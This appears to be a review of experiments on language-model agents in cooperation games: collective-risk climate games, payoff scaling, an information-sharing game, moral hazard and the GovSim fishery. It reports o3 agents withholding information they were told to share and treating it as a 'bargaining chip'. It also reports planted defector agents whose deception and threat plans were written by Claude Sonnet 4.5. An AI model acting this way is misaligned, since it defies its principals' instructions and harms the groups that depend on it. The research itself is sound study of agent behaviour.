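The researchers tested one model from each of five developers, all of the kind a firm might use to run many agents. Six copies of the same model played each game, with ten games at each of 11 risk levels. The prompt stated no goal, but it called the pool a "climate account", said the group must reach the target, and twice hinted at paying 2 units per round.

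The table shows the average number of units each player paid over a game. The last two columns cover all 11 risk levels.

| Model | Risk 0 | Risk 0.1 | Risk 0.5 | Risk 0.9 | Games reaching 120 (%) | Share of best possible payoff lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 98 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 70 | 25 |
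| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 2 | 57 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 100 | 80 |
| *Best for the group* | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 | – | 0 |

The best payment for the group jumps by 20 units at a risk of one half. But for every model except Grok 4.20, average payments at positive risks below one half were within 0.2 units of those at higher risks. Four of the five models paid about as much at zero risk as at other levels. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, paid nothing at zero risk and about 20 units at a risk of 0.1, so it responded to whether there was any risk but not to how large the risk was.

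People playing by the same rules reacted to the risk. In a 2008 experiment by Manfred Milinski and others, groups reached the target in half of their games at a risk of 0.9 and in none at 0.1.

Grok 4.20 paid more at a risk of 0.9 than at 0.1, but most of that increase disappeared when the researchers reran the same prompt. It also paid nearly as much at zero risk as at 0.9.

Qwen3-235B's players contributed their share for nine rounds, but in round ten 95% of them contributed nothing. The pool most often stood at 108 by then, and only 2 of 110 games reached the target. All 110 would have reached it if every player had repeated its round-nine contribution. At a risk of 0.9, Qwen's players ended with an average of 2.2 units, less than the 4 they would have had if nobody had contributed.

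Unlike last-round defection in a prisoner's dilemma, skipping this payment can greatly reduce the player's expected payoff. Suppose a player has paid 18 units, the pool stands at 108 and the other five are about to pay 2 each. Paying 2 more secures 20 units. Keeping the 2 leaves a 10% chance of 22 units and a 90% chance of nothing. Qwen skipped the last payment 93% of the time both when the group needed it and when the others' shares would have been enough, so it seems to have reacted to which round it was.

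Grok 4.20 players contributed more than they needed to. On average, their groups reached the 120-unit target in round seven, and each player then put in another 13 units. Grok and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both reached the target in every game, so a benchmark that counted only successes would rate them as equal, but Grok's players kept an average of 5 units and Gemini's kept 20.

GPT-5.6 Luna missed the target in 23 of the 100 games with a positive risk. In the last round, it nearly always contributed its 2 units if the group needed them, but withheld them about half the time if equal shares from the other players would be enough. Six copies that reason this way can each leave the contribution to the others. Groups that entered the last round ahead of schedule reached the target in only 27% of 26 games, while groups exactly on schedule reached it in 92% of 99 games.

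### What the prompt contributed

The hints about paying 2 units per round might have caused the payments, so Huynh and colleagues deleted them. No model paid significantly less. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still paid 2 a round, an amount it could work out from the target. Qwen's average payment rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units and Grok's from 35.1 to 40, everything it had, so the hints had been lowering both models' payments. Without the hints, Qwen's groups always reached the target, but they earned only about half as much as before because they overpaid.

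The team did not run that version at zero risk, but it tested two other changes there. One replaced loaded phrases with neutral ones, so the "climate account" became a shared account. The other kept the neutral wording and added an introduction that included the sentence "The only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows average payments.

| Model | Original, risk 0 | Neutral, risk 0 | Own cash only, risk 0 | Own cash only, risk 0.1 | Own cash only, risk 0.9 |
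|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When the risk was zero, neutral wording made little difference to payments. Stating the goal nearly ended payments by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and cut Qwen's by about three quarters. It hardly changed Grok 4.20's. Claude and Gemini could therefore act on the fact that paying was pointless, but did not under the original prompt.

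Even when the goal was stated, most models did not adjust their payments to the level of risk. Claude and Gemini already paid a full share at a risk of 0.1. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and an equal share at high risk.

The added sentence gives the models a goal and makes that goal selfish, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A prompt telling the models to maximise the group's cash would help separate them, because paying nothing is also the best way to meet that goal when the risk is zero. If payments stopped under that prompt too, a clear goal would have been enough to stop them. If payments continued, the models might be treating any payment into a common pool as good for the group.

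### Correct answers, unchanged payments

In another 150 games, the researchers questioned one player in separate calls and kept its answers out of the game. They asked whether a player earns more on average by paying 2 every round in a group that reaches the target or by paying nothing in a group that misses it. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84% of the time.

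At a risk of 0.1, these three models answered 97% of the time in rounds one and five that paying nothing earns more. They still paid an average of 20.1 units, about the same as the 20.3 they paid at a risk of 0.9. Qwen3-235B always gave that answer, whatever the risk, and Grok 4.20 usually did, but both kept paying.

The question specifies what the group achieves, while a player in the game has to guess. This hardly matters at a risk of 0.1, because a player who pays 20 units can never end with more than 20, and one who pays nothing gets at least 36 on average, whatever the others do. However, the question is about averages, so a player who badly wants to avoid losing everything could answer correctly and still pay.

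### Partners who make paying pointless

To see whether models adjust to other players, the researchers grouped one model with five scripted partners who all paid the same fixed amount each round. The model does best by paying nothing if the partners always pay 0, because the pool cannot get past 40, or if they always pay 4, because they fill it on their own by round six.

The table gives the model's average total payment. The last two columns show how much of it came after the outcome was settled.

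| Model | Partners pay 0 | Partners pay 2 | Partners pay 4 | Paid too late, partners pay 0 | Paid too late, partners pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

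No model paid zero in any of the 500 games where that was the best choice. This is a harsh test, because the models did not know their partners followed a script and may have paid early on to see how the partners would react. Late payments are a fairer test. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost stopped paying once paying could no longer matter, while Qwen and Grok paid 8 to 16 more units.

Risk again made little difference. With partners who always pay 2, a model does best to pay 0 in total when the risk is below one half and 20 when it is above, yet no model's average differed by more than 2 units between low and high risk. Other games used partners who copied the group's average. Across all 1,000 games of both kinds, the models played optimally in 186, and in all of those they paid exactly 20, the total they usually paid.

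### Mixed groups

A group that plans to pay exactly 120 misses the target if one player pays less than expected. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but five copies playing with one Qwen3-235B reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 playing with one Qwen3-235B reached it in all 30 games, because they paid slightly more than their share. Adding one Grok 4.20 player to five Qwen players was usually enough to reach the target (25 of 30 games).

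Grok's overpayment benefited the other players more than it benefited Grok. Everyone in a group faces the same outcome, so a player who pays less than another always keeps more on average, unless a missed target means certain loss. A single GPT-5.6 Luna player grouped with five copies of Grok paid only 10.5 units. In the same position, Gemini paid 14.6 and Claude paid 16.1.

Huynh and colleagues then used the payoffs to simulate which model would spread if agents tended to copy those that earned more. In a population of six, all playing in one group, Qwen had the largest long-run share at all three risk levels tested. At a risk of 0.9, the resulting mix of models reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, Gemini took over almost completely at risks of 0.5 and 0.9. Qwen's missed payments hurt its own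 groups, and in a larger population some groups have no Qwen player and succeed.

The result for the population of six depends on how strongly agents favour high earners. When the researchers weakened that tendency, GPT-5.6 Luna narrowly led at the two higher risks.

### Why the models pay

Strong risk aversion could explain why payments stay flat at positive risks. Economists often measure it with a coefficient γ, using the utility function *w*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ) for final wealth *w*. A player with γ = 0 cares only about the average, and a higher γ means a stronger preference for safety. A player prefers 20 units for certain to a 1 − *p* chance of 40 when

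γ ≥ 1 − log₂(1/(1 − *p*))

At a risk of 0.1, the player chooses the certain 20 only if γ is at least 0.85. If γ is 1 or more, the player chooses it at any positive risk. This fits GPT-5.6 Luna under the original prompt, and Claude and Gemini once the prompt stated the goal. It cannot explain payments made at zero risk or after the outcome is settled, because those payments don't reduce the risk.

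Another possibility is that the equal split acts as a focal point, an answer so obvious that players settle on it without discussion. Without the hints, 98% of Gemini's players still paid exactly 2 in every round at risks of 0.1 and 0.9. A focal point can explain why a model pays 20 units instead of 10 or 30, but not why it pays at all when there is nothing to prevent. This explanation also doesn't fit Grok, which usually paid far more.

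Arithmetic errors may account for some of the late payments. The prompt listed every past payment but not the pool's total, so by the last round a model had to add up 54 numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually managed this. When copies of Claude played together and the pool was already full before the last round, 89% of players paid nothing in that round. Grok may have made errors in the addition. At zero risk, however, paying is pointless whatever the total, so such errors would not explain payments there.

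A trained habit of contributing unless told otherwise could explain why models paid even at zero risk, and why three of them paid much less when the prompt said that only their own cash mattered. But the study did not vary training, so the main support for this explanation is that the other explanations fail. It also doesn't explain why Grok kept paying under the selfish goal even though it answered every question about the rules correctly.

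The evidence comes from five models playing one game in English, with ten games per condition and a single version of the goal sentence. The Qwen and Grok versions lacked built-in reasoning. Grok's overpayment and Qwen's skipped last payment depended on the prompt's wording. One rewording cut Grok's average payment from 35.1 to 20.6 units, and the share of Qwen players who skipped the last payment ranged from 41% to 100% across prompts. When the risk was above zero, the other models' payments varied less across prompts, except that GPT-5.6 Luna paid less when the prompt stated the goal.

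### Multiplying every payoff

Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten doesn't change how each player ranks the outcomes, nor does it change the Nash equilibria. A model that only maximizes its stated payoffs should therefore play as before. A change in risk, however, can change the best choice.

Two studies tested this with FAIRGAME, a program that runs the same games across different models, languages and personas. Both used a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs given as penalties to minimise. Each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 10.

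*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested models in English and Vietnamese with these penalties multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern. The paper also reports that the smallest penalties led to more defection across models, which is hard to reconcile with its result for Mistral Large. GPT-4o and Mistral Large often defected in Vietnamese even when both players had a cooperative persona.

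Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, with 10,000 games, five languages and ten payoff multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. Four of their five models also appear in the collective-risk study. The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the multipliers. The last two columns show how many percentage points more each model cooperated when the prompt said "You are cooperative" than when it said "You are selfish".

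| Model | Lowest rate (%) | Highest rate (%) | Persona effect, multiplier 0.1 or less | Persona effect, multiplier 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1 | 45.2 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 68.0 | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2 | 87.2 | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9 | 49.4 | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 91.0 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Grok 4.20 mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary in size. GPT-5.4 Nano also cooperated more as the penalties grew, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. The largest changes came at the low end of the scale, and raising the penalties from ordinary to very large had no consistent effect. People usually respond only modestly to the size of the stakes, and mostly when the stakes are large relative to their income.

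Results also varied with the language of the prompt. For every model, the gap between the lowest and highest rates was about twice as wide in some languages as in others, and for four of the five models the gap was widest in English. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties and then tell the model to maximise its reward, so language is not the only difference between the prompts.

With the smallest penalties, all five models cooperated more when the prompt told them to be selfish. Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including differences in training and the way models process small decimals. The models may also have mistaken the penalties for gains. In that case, cooperating would appear to earn 10 instead of 6 against a defector and 2 instead of 0 against a cooperator, so some of the measured cooperation would have been an attempt to be selfish. The 2025 study suggests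 that Claude 3.5 Haiku may have made a similar mistake when it seemed to seek large penalties in Vietnamese with a multiplier of 0.1. Han and colleagues confirmed that their program scored the options correctly, but this does not show that the models understood them.

### Changing what a contribution earns

The 2025 study also changed incentives that should affect whether players contribute. In a three-player public goods game, each player contributed 10 units or nothing, and the researchers set the multiplication factor at 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. At 1.1, a player who contributes loses 6.3 units after receiving a share of the pool, and the group's total rises by only 1 unit. At 2.9, the player loses 0.3 units and the group's total rises by 19.

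GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large all cooperated more as the factor rose, in both languages, although each condition had only about six to ten runs. The prompt told each model to maximise its own payoff, and contributing lowers that payoff in any single round at all three factors. An agent that gives some weight to the group's payoff could still switch from keeping to contributing as the factor rises, so these results are consistent with the models actually weighing private gain against group gain.

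These models may have responded because their prompt included some of the calculation. It stated what a player would gain or lose by contributing alone and what each would gain if all three contributed. The collective-risk prompt had no such comparison, and its one worked example showed a player contributing 2 units every round.

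## Sharing information when it costs the sender nothing

An agent that refuses to help in a social dilemma may just be protecting its own payoff. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that reason by building a game in which helping another agent doesn't reduce the helper's payoff. An agent that still fails to help is either unwilling for some other reason or not competent enough, and they tried to distinguish these two causes.

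### A game with free requests and free answers

Ten copies of one model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The game has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with its own set. An agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces picked at random, so it has to get most of them from other agents. A public directory lists which agents hold each piece.

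On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times. It keeps a copy of every piece it sends. Each submitted task earns its owner $10,000 and is replaced by a new one. The prompt instructs every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others.

Sending a piece leaves the sender's payoff unchanged and can raise the group's. An agent should therefore send the piece whenever the weight *a* from earlier is below 1, and a purely selfish agent (*a* = 1) has no reason to prefer either choice. Withholding makes sense for an agent that wants to finish ahead of the others or hopes to trade the piece for one it needs. But trading gains nothing if the other agents follow their instructions, because they would send the needed piece anyway.

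To find the highest achievable output, the team wrote a program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits every task as soon as it can. It collects the pieces in one round and submits in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can do this ten times in 20 rounds, completing 200 tasks. The program averaged 204 because pieces spread during the game and later tasks need fewer requests.

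### Eight models against the ceiling

The table gives each model's output as a percentage of those 204 tasks, averaged over five games. The last two columns come from a second experiment, described below. The share of requests answered can exceed 100% because it includes pieces that nobody requested.

| Model | Requests answered (%) | Output, normal game (%) | Output, program makes requests (%) | Output, program sends pieces (%) |
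|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 108.1 | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.7 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 94.6 | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4 | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 65.9 | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 60.1 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 77.0 | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

In the normal game, o3-mini completed three times as many tasks as o3, the more capable model from the same developer. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which also reasons before it answers, came first, so the free-riding that other researchers found in reasoning models does not explain the ranking.

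Yadav and colleagues measured general capability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. The correlation between rating and output was only 0.16, but with eight models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship in either direction is still possible. The results do show that a highly rated model can do badly at a simple cooperative task.

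### Separating willingness from competence

A group may complete few tasks because its agents don't send pieces of information, don't ask for them, or forget to submit. To separate these causes, the team replaced one side of the exchange at a time with a program.

In one version, the program requests every missing piece from every agent that holds it, and repeats this each round. The agents still decide whether to send the pieces, so the team interprets low output as unwillingness. In the other version, the program answers every request truthfully and the agents only have to ask and submit, so low output points to a lack of competence.

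Gemini-2.5-Flash seems willing to share but bad at asking. Its output rose from 30.5% to 86.4% when the program made the requests and fell slightly when the program sent the pieces. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also did best when the program made the requests. o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini showed the opposite pattern, reaching more than 90% of the ceiling when the program sent the pieces and less than 20% when it made the requests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models understand the game and withhold information.

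### Why o3-mini's output collapsed

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with o3-mini's behaviour in the normal game, where it answered 94.6% of requests. When a program made the requests instead, o3-mini's output fell from 50.4% to 17.2% of the ceiling, or from 103 tasks to 35, although it had no obvious reason to start withholding information.

When requests were automated, o3-mini answered 76.5% of them. The refusals could explain the fall if they last, because an agent cannot discard a task, and a piece that never arrives blocks one of its two slots for the rest of the game. If every missing piece had a 76.5% chance of arriving each round and agents submitted everything they could, the group would complete about 140 tasks. If 23.5% of the missing pieces never arrived, it would complete only about 13. The group actually completed 35, which is between these figures, so withholding could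 in principle be the cause.

But o3-mini also submitted less of its finished work with automated requests, turning in 60.7% of the tasks for which it held all four pieces, compared with 95.4% in the normal game. An agent that fails to submit a finished task loses its own revenue, so neither selfishness nor a wish to beat the others explains the drop. The agents may have lost track of finished tasks among the incoming requests. o3-mini's groups exchanged an estimated 450 messages per game normally and 815 with automated requests, based on multiplying the reported messages per task by the number of tasks.

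Unwillingness explains GPT-5-mini's results even less well. The model answered a larger share of requests when the program made the requests (65.0%, up from 45.4%), but its output halved. Like o3-mini, it left many more finished tasks unsubmitted.

If these models are overloaded, the version in which the program sends the information would also overstate their competence, because they no longer have to answer requests. In that version, o3 submitted every task it could complete, compared with 44.6% in the normal game. Its 94.9% therefore shows that it can ask and submit when it has little else to do.

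The evidence for overload is also inconclusive. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 coped well with automated requests, so any overload must reflect the limits of particular models. In another test, which doubled the number of agents to 20, o3-mini completed almost as large a share of the approximate maximum number of tasks as it did with ten agents. The team reports that the share of finished tasks o3-mini submitted fell from 95.4% to 46.8%, but these percentages seem to measure different things, because 46.8% is also o3-mini's 187 completed tasks divided by 400, the approximate maximum for 20 agents.

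The 94.6% figure is uncertain. An appendix table gives 70.5% for what appear to be the same games, perhaps because it counts answers differently. If 70.5% is the right comparison, o3-mini did not become less willing to answer. A cleaner experiment would have the program submit finished tasks as well as make the requests, so that agents decide only whether to send information.

### What the agents wrote

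Each turn, the prompt required agents to write "private thoughts" that the other agents could not see. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting one's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and 2.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. The rate was 0.3% or less for the other five models, including o3-mini.

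One copy of o3 wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", and GPT-5-mini proposed direct swaps. Gemini-2.5-Pro planned to answer other agents' requests first, to build goodwill. Word searches can miscount, since they may match thoughts that reject withholding information as well as thoughts that plan it, but such errors are unlikely to explain the wide gap between o3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro.

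The search is evidence against o3-mini deliberately withholding information. Only 0.1% of its thoughts matched the search, although its games in this analysis averaged just 27 tasks, fewer than the 35 with automated requests. Unwillingness is therefore a good explanation for some of o3's failures but not for o3-mini's.

The prompt may have encouraged o3's bargaining, because nothing in it indicates that senders keep the information they send, and it describes sending as a way to "transfer" information. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", which suggests it thought it would lose the piece it sent. An attentive agent could have noticed the mistake, because a sample prompt from the middle of a game still lists the pieces the agent has already sent.

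Yadav and colleagues call the trading language spontaneous because the game has no market. But the prompt shows a board with every agent's revenue in dollars, which could lead a model to treat the others as competitors.

### Three remedies

The team then tried three changes to the normal game:

- **An explicit protocol.** The prompt tells agents to request everything they need, send what others request and submit tasks as soon as they can.
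- **A small bonus.** An agent earns $1,000 for each piece it shares, a tenth of what a task pays.
- **Hidden progress.** The prompt leaves out the revenue board and public system messages.

The table gives the number of tasks completed.

| Model | Normal game | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 | 125.8 | 112.2 |
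| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |

If a model withholds information because it gains nothing by sending it, a bonus should help more than a protocol that explains what to do. Of the three models the team classed as unwilling, only o3 fits this prediction. The protocol helped GPT-5-mini and o3-mini more than the bonus did, as would be expected if their main problem was organising the work. However, the protocol also tells agents to send information, so the comparison does not cleanly separate unwillingness from trouble organising the work.

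Even for o3, the bonus affected more than information sharing. With the bonus, o3 answered 68.6% of requests, up from 60.1%, and submitted 77.4% of its finished tasks, up from 44.6%, although the bonus did not reward submitting. The protocol nearly doubled o3's output, but o3 did not answer more requests (56.5%).

When the other agents' progress was hidden, GPT-4.1-mini completed more than twice as many tasks, though still only 25, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer. This version of the experiment also deleted the agents' record of their own past thoughts, so it cannot show how much of either change came from hiding the revenue board.

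Training is another possible remedy. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) trained models with rewards for exchanging useful information. Qwen3-8B then disclosed 74.3% of its private information instead of 68.5%. But across three models and three tests, the rate of failures due to withholding hardly changed (18.5% and 18.7%).

### Newer models

More recent experiments with capable models had different results. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, tested whether 13 current models share information without being told to. Five copies of a model each had to predict the outputs of the same eight hidden mathematical functions after trying each function on only eight inputs. The copies were not told that they had the same functions. In one version, the prompt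 mentioned a shared message board but not other agents or cooperation, and each agent's goal was its own score.

OpenAI's stronger models posted more messages. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of the four tested, posted none, while GPT-6.1 Sol averaged about 28 per run and GPT-6 Astra about 35. Google's Argon 4 posted about 29 and gained the most from the board, raising its average score from 0.63 to 0.94 out of 1. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 posted no messages.

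Nobody had asked these models for anything, so their silence was not a refusal. Posting may also be self-interested, since an agent that starts an exchange may get useful data back. Eichhorn and colleagues did not run different models together, so it is unknown whether the silent ones would have answered another model's request.

Models that share information freely may stop when sharing lowers their own score. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) had two agents each choose among options, one of which was secretly unsafe. Only the other agent could find out which and then post a warning, but investigating meant being charged a fee and giving up the chance to earn 0.35 points on its own question. If both agents investigate, post warnings and choose correctly, the pair scores 0.65 minus the fee, compared with 0.35 if both stick to their own questions, so helping is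 better for the pair when the fee is below 0.30.

Claude Opus 4.8 investigated every time with no fee and 13% of the time at a fee of 0.40. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 99% at a fee of 0.15 to 4% at 0.40. Both models helped mainly when it was worthwhile for the pair. Fable 5 investigated only 56% of the time with no fee, and its pairs never succeeded at any fee.

In a second experiment, Malenfant gave the models explicit private payoffs and scripted partners. When investigating lowered the agent's own payoff but benefited the group, Fable 5 still investigated 97.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 46.3%. Both models could correctly identify which choice gave them the higher payoff, and in their written reasons they sometimes put the other agent's safety first. So Fable 5 looked unhelpful in one version of the game and almost unconditionally helpful in the other.

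Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that some agents in a real incident gave up their own runs to help other agents. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, came from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

### One defector in a group

If one of the ten agents in the information game never sent anything and the other nine played perfectly, those nine would complete about 33 tasks between them instead of 180. About 35% of their new tasks would need at least one of the defector's ten pieces, and each such task would block a slot permanently. The defector would still complete its usual 20 tasks, so it would finish far ahead of each of the others without earning anything extra.

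Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, measured the damage an uncooperative agent does in GovSim, a game in which agents talk before harvesting a shared resource. Four agents played for up to 12 rounds, and in some games one of them followed a plan for greed, deception, threats, punishment, grabbing early or panic buying. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote several plans for each behaviour, picked the most effective and revised it as the game went on.

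The table compares games with and without such a defector. Overuse is the share of harvests above the sustainable level.

| Model | Rounds survived, no defector | Rounds survived, one defector | Overuse, no defector (%) | Overuse, one defector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 62.9 |
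| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 | 76.7 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24.4 | 31.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 43.0 | 80.0 |

Cooperative agents kept the resource perfectly stable only with the two GPT models, although the paper's abstract makes the claim for cooperative agents in general. The other four models sometimes or always exhausted the resource even without a defector. Because the experimenters planted the defector and chose its plan because it was effective, the results show how fragile these groups are but do not measure how often models defect on their own.

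Agents that were greedy or grabbed early destroyed the resource fastest. Groups lasted longer with a deceptive agent, and longest with a punishing agent, which cooperated until another agent took too much.

At least one other agent probably overharvested along with the defector. In the Llama-3.1-405B groups, overuse rose from 8.3% without a defector to 62.9% with one, but a single defector can account for at most 25% of harvests if all four agents harvest every round. The other three agents may have copied the defector or kept taking their usual amount after the stock had become too small to sustain it.

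## Shared resources and talk between agents

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a game that tests whether a group of models can manage a shared resource without rules imposed from outside. Kulshreshtha and colleagues later planted a defector in this game.

### A year of fishing

Five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent decides privately how much to catch. The program then announces all the catches, and the agents discuss them freely. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run lasts at most 12 months.

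If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so the group can repeat this every month and each agent ends the year with 120 tons. If one agent instead takes 20 tons and the others take 10 each, the 40 tons left grow to only 80. The same catches in the second month leave 20 tons, which grow to 40, so the lake can't supply the 60 tons needed to repeat those catches in the third month.

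The greedy agent loses by this too, unless the others catch less to compensate. If they each cut their catch to 2.5 tons for one month, the lake would refill. They could then take 7.5 tons each a month while the greedy agent kept taking 20.

Two other scenarios use the same numbers. In one, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a common pasture. In the other, factory owners decide how much to produce, and each pallet of goods pollutes 1% of a shared river.

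Only 5 of the 13 models in the main results ever sustained a resource for 12 months. GPT-4o did so in 53% of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. Most of the others exhausted the resource with their first harvest. The agents could not talk until after that harvest, so discussion could not have helped these models.

### Taking talk away

When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion for the four models that had survived most often, overuse rose by 22%. If this means percentage points, overuse roughly doubled, because the same models had overused the resource in about 24% of harvests when they could talk.

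In most conversations, the agents settled on limits at or below the sustainable level. An agent that had caught too much usually avoided the subject instead of arguing for a larger share.

Talk may have helped mainly by correcting mistakes. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model on its own how much to harvest, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. In a group that talks, one agent that names the right limit can be enough to correct the others. An agent that overfishes in the no-talk test may therefore be confused rather than selfish, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

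The team also tested how talk affected an agent told to be selfish. Four copies of GPT-4o fished together for three months before a newcomer joined, instructed to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent from 66 to 35 tons. In some runs, the newcomer caught a lot at first and cut back after the others objected.

### "What if everybody does that?"

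In moral philosophy, universalisation means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. To prompt this reasoning, Piatti and colleagues added a one-sentence warning to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing scenario with three runs per condition. Each of the eight models tested in both studies got the same pass or fail result as before. The table gives the average number of months survived and includes four models new to the test.

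| Model | Original prompt | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 (new) | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini (new) | 1 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (new) | 1 | 7.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (new) | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 |

The effect is large, but the sentence both prompts the agent to imagine everyone acting alike and gives it the sustainable limit, which many models could not work out. With the sentence in its memory, GPT-4o-mini went from emptying the lake in the first month to catching an average of exactly 10 tons, which suggests that it simply used the limit as its answer. Testing a prompt that gives the limit without mentioning everyone else would show how much the moral reasoning adds.

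The story used to present the game also affected how long the models lasted. In a version where housemates must clear away rubbish before it makes the house unlivable, 8 of 11 models lasted the full 12 months in every run. Only 3 of the same 11 did so in the fishery, although Curvo and colleagues describe the two games as mathematically equivalent. They suggest that the models, like people, try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. The agents in the rubbish game also discussed taking turns, as people do with chores, but agents in the fishery never did.

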